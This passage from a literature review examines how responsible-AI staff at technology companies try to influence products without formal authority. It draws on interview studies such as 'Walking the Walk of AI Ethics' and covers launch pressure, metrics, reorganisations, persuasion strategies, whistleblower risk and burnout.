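Ruster synthesised the literature and reached a compatible conclusion, naming "power to act" as one of four common barriers to RAI. The others are the belief that technology is neutral, organisational culture, and modularity, which means dividing a system into parts that separate teams or companies build. Ruster argues that technical approaches are too narrow to address all of these barriers. Better software for measuring bias would help the data scientist at the ranking company find the problem sooner, but it would not give anyone the right to delay the release.

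Modularity also raises a difficulty that the 2021 framework barely covers. Its four questions are for a single organisation, but many companies now build products on models they buy from others. Deng and colleagues report that these companies may know little about how the supplier designed the model, while the supplier may lack the user data needed to test it for bias. RAI staff could therefore have a veto over their company's ranking software but be unable to find out whether they should use that veto.

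## "Walking the Walk of AI Ethics" (2023): persuasion without authority, and who bears the risk

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues studied how ethics workers got anything done and what happened to them when they raised objections. Most of the workers they spoke to lacked the power to stop a harmful product, which the practitioners in the 2021 study had wanted, and could only try to talk their colleagues out of it.

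### The interviews

The researchers spent about 40 hours in 2022 at public talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. They drew up a list of 85 people to interview, added others through referrals and LinkedIn's suggestions, and contacted more than 150. Many declined, citing confidentiality agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy.

Twenty-five people agreed to take part, and the lead author interviewed each for 30 to 70 minutes. Most were current or former ethics workers. Four worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI, and the researchers included them to learn how colleagues see ethics staff. Four interviewees refused to be recorded, partly because they saw a risk to their jobs.

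The interviewees worked at companies with about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees, so the findings may not apply to startups. One of the four authors worked at Google Research. The 40 hours of observation took place at public events, so the evidence about life inside companies comes almost entirely from the interviews.

### Policies, practices and results

Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its daily practice, or between that practice and its intended results. In a school with the first kind, the head teacher announces a new teaching method, but teachers do not use it and the head is not in the classroom to see. In a school with the second kind, teachers use the method but pupils learn no more than before, and the school plays down the test scores that would show this.

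In the first form, a company that sells applicant-ranking software might promise to test every release for bias, but no team runs the tests. In the second, a team tests every release and files the results, but the software keeps rejecting more women than men.

Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics a likely case of the second form of decoupling. They rely on Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, who argued in 2012 that public pressure for transparency has made it embarrassing for organisations to ignore their own policies. Organisations therefore carry out the policies without establishing whether they work, especially where results are hard to measure. Decoupling does not require bad faith, so it can occur in companies that are not ethics washing.

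Later research suggests that companies have made more progress in adopting ethics procedures than in changing their products. Deng and colleagues report that recent studies describe mandatory checks and internal audits, whereas earlier studies found only principles. But Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff who had spread new procedures still often failed to change the direction of products.

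Some product staff barely knew that ethics teams existed. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director they call Siva, whose company had a fairness team. He bristled when asked whether he had ever consulted it, and said the company was well managed, so "issues like that rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Replies from six acquaintances cannot show how common this is, and the researchers leave that question to future work.

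### From institutional to ethics entrepreneurs

If formal policies do not reliably change products, any change depends on individuals. Sociologists use the term "institutional entrepreneur" for someone who breaks with an organisation's accepted way of working and tries to make a different one standard. They must identify a failing, justify a remedy and win allies. Ali and colleagues adapt the term to "ethics entrepreneur", an ethics worker who lacks formal authority and tries to establish new practices by persuasion.

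"Walking the Walk of AI Ethics" quotes a 1988 work by Paul DiMaggio, in which new institutions arise when organised people have "sufficient resources" to create them. This fits ethics entrepreneurs imperfectly, because they usually have to ask someone else for the resources. Most of the difficulties they described follow from that.

### Launches decide priorities

Product managers control the resources an ethics worker needs, such as money to replace or relabel a flawed dataset and staff time to test a model for fairness. If the company has not set aside a budget for this work, the ethics worker asks the product team to pay from its own.

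Teams usually gave a friendly answer. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, said nobody was hostile, but teams would tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Executives set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and a former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team in delaying a launch.

Timing made this worse, because teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when a serious objection meant redoing months of work. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined while a product was still an idea. Several gave an example in which the right solution was to leave AI out of a feature, which a team is unlikely to accept after it has trained a model.

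### Ethics lacks the right numbers

Technology companies often guide their teams with a "North Star" metric, a single measure of success such as revenue or monthly users, and employees' promotions depend on improving it. Some product teams assumed that a fairness fix would make their models less accurate, although Dave, who worked in trust and safety, said he had not seen that happen.

Ethics staff therefore tried to produce numbers of their own, which could be almost impossible. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. To do this, they had to link activity on the platform to harm outside it, which the company's data systems were not built to do. During his internship, he saw no evidence that was concrete enough. The company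 favoured engagement by default, so only the people asking for caution had to prove their case.

Engineers also wanted numbers. When one interviewee recommended software for measuring fairness, the engineers asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often no law or agreed standard set one.

### Reorganisations break relationships

Large technology companies often reorganise their teams, in keeping with "agile" development, which favours short tasks, fast releases and changes of direction. James had three bosses during a three-month internship. He could not find out what earlier colleagues had learned, which might have kept him from repeating projects they had already tried.

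Reorganisations probably hurt ethics entrepreneurs more than most employees. An engineer whose manager changes still has the authority to edit the code, but an ethics worker who relies mainly on a product manager's trust has to build that trust again with someone new. Reorganisation is the least documented of the three barriers, though. Several interviewees mentioned frequent reorganisations, but James's internship is the only detailed case, and the authors infer the damage to relationships rather than tracing it.

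Some companies have gone further and closed teams. Twitter laid off most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, including its head, Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Microsoft cut its ethics and society team in early 2023 but kept its Office of Responsible AI. Later that year Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI work. As at Microsoft and Meta, closing a team does not necessarily end all RAI work at a company, but it does scatter the people who knew whom to ask. Deng and colleagues cite several studies in which design, user research and policy roles in RAI offered little job security.

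### How ethics staff persuade

Kate, a doctoral student who had held ethics roles at several companies, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams because she found the words loaded. She learned each team's jargon and told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product." Dave asked around to find out who had the most influence on a team and made sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Ayesha, another doctoral student, had to judge how often she could message engineers before they lost patience.

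Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, in *RAI Advocacy* (2025), examined this persuasion in more detail. They interviewed 22 people who described themselves as RAI advocates, 16 of them at the company where two of the authors worked. Only eight had RAI in their job descriptions. The authors treat communication as the means by which an organisation takes shape: employees settle what counts as a risk, and how much it matters, by talking about it. They identified 14 strategies, including these:

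- One advocate gave executives a table with 50 rows, each marked red to show that the company was still at the "crawl" stage of a crawl-walk-run scale. When they asked how to reach "walk", the advocate presented a timeline and the staff it would take.
- Another told product teams that they were already doing RAI work, for example when they decided not to run AI on confidential emails.
- Some wrote a single page or a short set of slides that a sympathetic manager could take to more senior people.
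- Advocates at companies with a formal RAI policy relied on it heavily to show that RAI applied to a particular product, but many avoided invoking it directly if another approach would do. One compared it to a hammer, best used to tap a nail gently into place before anyone strikes it hard.

Personal stories could be powerful but risky. One advocate had worked with managers to build a business case around what customers wanted, but an executive kept treating the presentation as an accusation of racism.

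Duran and colleagues conclude that advocacy is still necessary when a company has formal policies, because someone has to show a team how a general rule applies to its product. They did not test whether any of the strategies changed a product.

### Reaching colleagues who don't care

Relying on persuasion makes protection uneven. Ethics entrepreneurs in the 2023 study worked most closely with receptive teams and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones. An advocate in the 2025 study did the same and found it draining to work with people who did not care. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it can leave the least interested teams' products with the least scrutiny.

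*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* is about these colleagues, who have neither a prior commitment to RAI nor a formal role in it. It calls them "non-champions". At the organisation the researchers observed, a data scientist filling in a design template skipped the section on fairness. Another team completed its RAI templates only afterwards, to show clients that it had complied.

The researchers then built a tool that uses a language model to write short stories about harms a team's own system might cause. In one, software that schedules lift repairs detects that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift, so it keeps postponing its maintenance until a disabled employee is trapped for hours. The researchers wanted the stories to be surprising and specific because practitioners had grown used to headlines about biased hiring software and did not connect them with their own work.

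In a study of 29 practitioners, mostly non-champions, those who saw these stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw plainer ones, and added five times as many new categories of harm. This evidence is unusually direct for a field that relies mostly on interviews, and it suggests that indifference can change. But the study only measured attention during an exercise, and a data scientist who spots a new harm still needs the product manager to fund a fix.

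### How the risk shifts to individuals

When a company has no agreed procedure for delaying a launch, a delay is seen as the doing of the person who asked for it. Sam said it was risky to call loudly for more caution, because the process had no step for it and she had to appeal to senior leaders. A colleague who ignored the problem and met the deadline would do better on the measures that decide promotions.

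Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer and left because of this pressure. He realised that if a serious problem came up around a launch, he would be the one to see it and would effectively have to become the whistleblower, but "there were really no protections in place for me". He added that ethics workers are often too junior to make such decisions.

Ali and colleagues argue that workers from marginalised backgrounds bear more of this risk because they may feel more obliged to speak up and may meet more hostility when they do. Ayesha, a Black woman, said the people most invested in the work tended to belong to marginalised groups, and that it "hits differently" for someone who has experienced discrimination. Some of the responses she received in professional settings reminded her of white supremacist threads on Reddit, and she felt she had to answer them diplomatically.

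Many interviewees cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while the company said she had resigned. These interviewees saw the case as evidence of what could happen to someone like her who objected. Such a case can discourage people at other companies from speaking up, whichever account they believe.

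The argument is plausible, and the incident in which an executive heard a business case as an accusation of racism gives it some independent support. But Ali and colleagues did not compare promotions, dismissals or departures across groups, so their interviews show that some marginalised workers experience the risk as greater but cannot establish how much greater it is.

### The evidence on burnout

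Several studies report that RAI work is exhausting, though the evidence is thinner than its frequent repetition suggests.

Rakova and colleagues mention that a few interviewees described stress related to the work, and that some people's tone of voice changed when they discussed ethical tensions or accountability. Some interviewees left their organisations between the interviews in late 2019 and October 2020. Rakova and colleagues suggest studying these observations further. They do not report why people left, and the period included the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic.

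Ali and colleagues warn that the extra burden could push marginalised workers out of a company "from sheer exhaustion" or through retaliation, though this is a prediction rather than a count of people who left.

Duran and colleagues' interviewees gave fuller accounts. They found it taxing to do unpaid extra work and to have requests for resources repeatedly turned down. Many saw RAI as a personal cause, so they took rejections personally. Several wondered how long they could continue. However, the interviewers had raised the subject themselves by asking how people found support when drained.

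Deng and colleagues give the most specific explanation for burnout. They name understaffing as a major driver and cite six studies. When RAI teams have too few people, practitioners take on work beyond their formal roles, which adds to their hours and stress. If this is right, resilience training would help less than hiring.

Malone-Gawu's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), describes "emotional and moral fatigue" among AI practitioners. One was tired of raising fairness in meetings that always ended with targets and deadlines. Another said, "You end up being the conscience in the room, and that gets heavy." Malone-Gawu also reports greater strain among women and racial minorities. Fatigue was a supplementary finding of a study about bias, and the dissertation gives the number of interviewees as nine in most places, ten in a table and eleven elsewhere.

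None of these five works reports measuring burnout with a validated scale, such as the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which researchers have used in many occupations. Readers therefore can't tell whether RAI staff are more burnt out than other engineers and managers at the same companies, who also face deadlines and reorganisations. The interviews do identify a strain that other staff may not share, which is being responsible for preventing harm without the authority to do so.

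### What might help

A compulsory impact assessment at the start of development would involve ethics staff before a team has committed to a design. If a committee then decides on sensitive cases, an employee like Dave no longer has to deliver the bad news alone. But making assessments compulsory gets forms completed more reliably than it gets teams to pay attention to them, as the team that filled in its templates for clients shows. Assessments could bring practice into line with policy without achieving the intended results.

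Interviewees in the 2023 study agreed that regulation would make executives take ethics seriously, especially if it carried financial penalties. They also hoped it would settle questions they were answering on their own, such as how much less accurate a model may be for one group than for another. Some engineers asked for a numerical threshold. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief based on the study, supports regulation but advises governments against fixed thresholds, which could backfire because one measure may not suit every product. It also warns that requiring every platform to collect demographic data about its users could do harm.

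The brief recommends that both companies and governments strengthen whistleblower protection. This would help most in the situation Dave feared, where someone reports a serious problem and the employer retaliates. It would help less with a missed promotion, where punishment is hard to prove, or with colleagues who quietly stop inviting an ethics worker to meetings. Deng and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that recommend giving practitioners a route outside the company when internal channels fail, and consider it an open question how non-profits, journalists or other third parties could support one.

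### Individual effort and collective action

One objection to calling these workers entrepreneurs is that the word suggests success depends on skill and initiative. A company could then respond to the research by teaching its ethics staff to persuade better, without changing launch dates, metrics or authority. It could use a list of 14 communication strategies in the same way.

Ali and colleagues think ethics entrepreneurs can gradually establish new practices, and see some hope in their existence, but caution against relying on individuals "rather than collective action and structural reform". They cite growing organisation among technology workers as a sign that employees can press for change together. One advocate interviewed by Duran and colleagues thought the work impossible without some kind of collective action, even if only an informal network of people planning across the company.

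Such a network can share the workload, preserve contacts through a reorganisation, and make it harder for a manager to dismiss an objection as one difficult employee's opinion. But it cannot delay a launch unless someone with authority agrees. Duran and colleagues want companies to recognise and reward advocacy now, and eventually to make it unnecessary by building RAI into ordinary product work. They doubt this will happen without commitment from top executives, and one of their interviewees did not think the executives cared at all.
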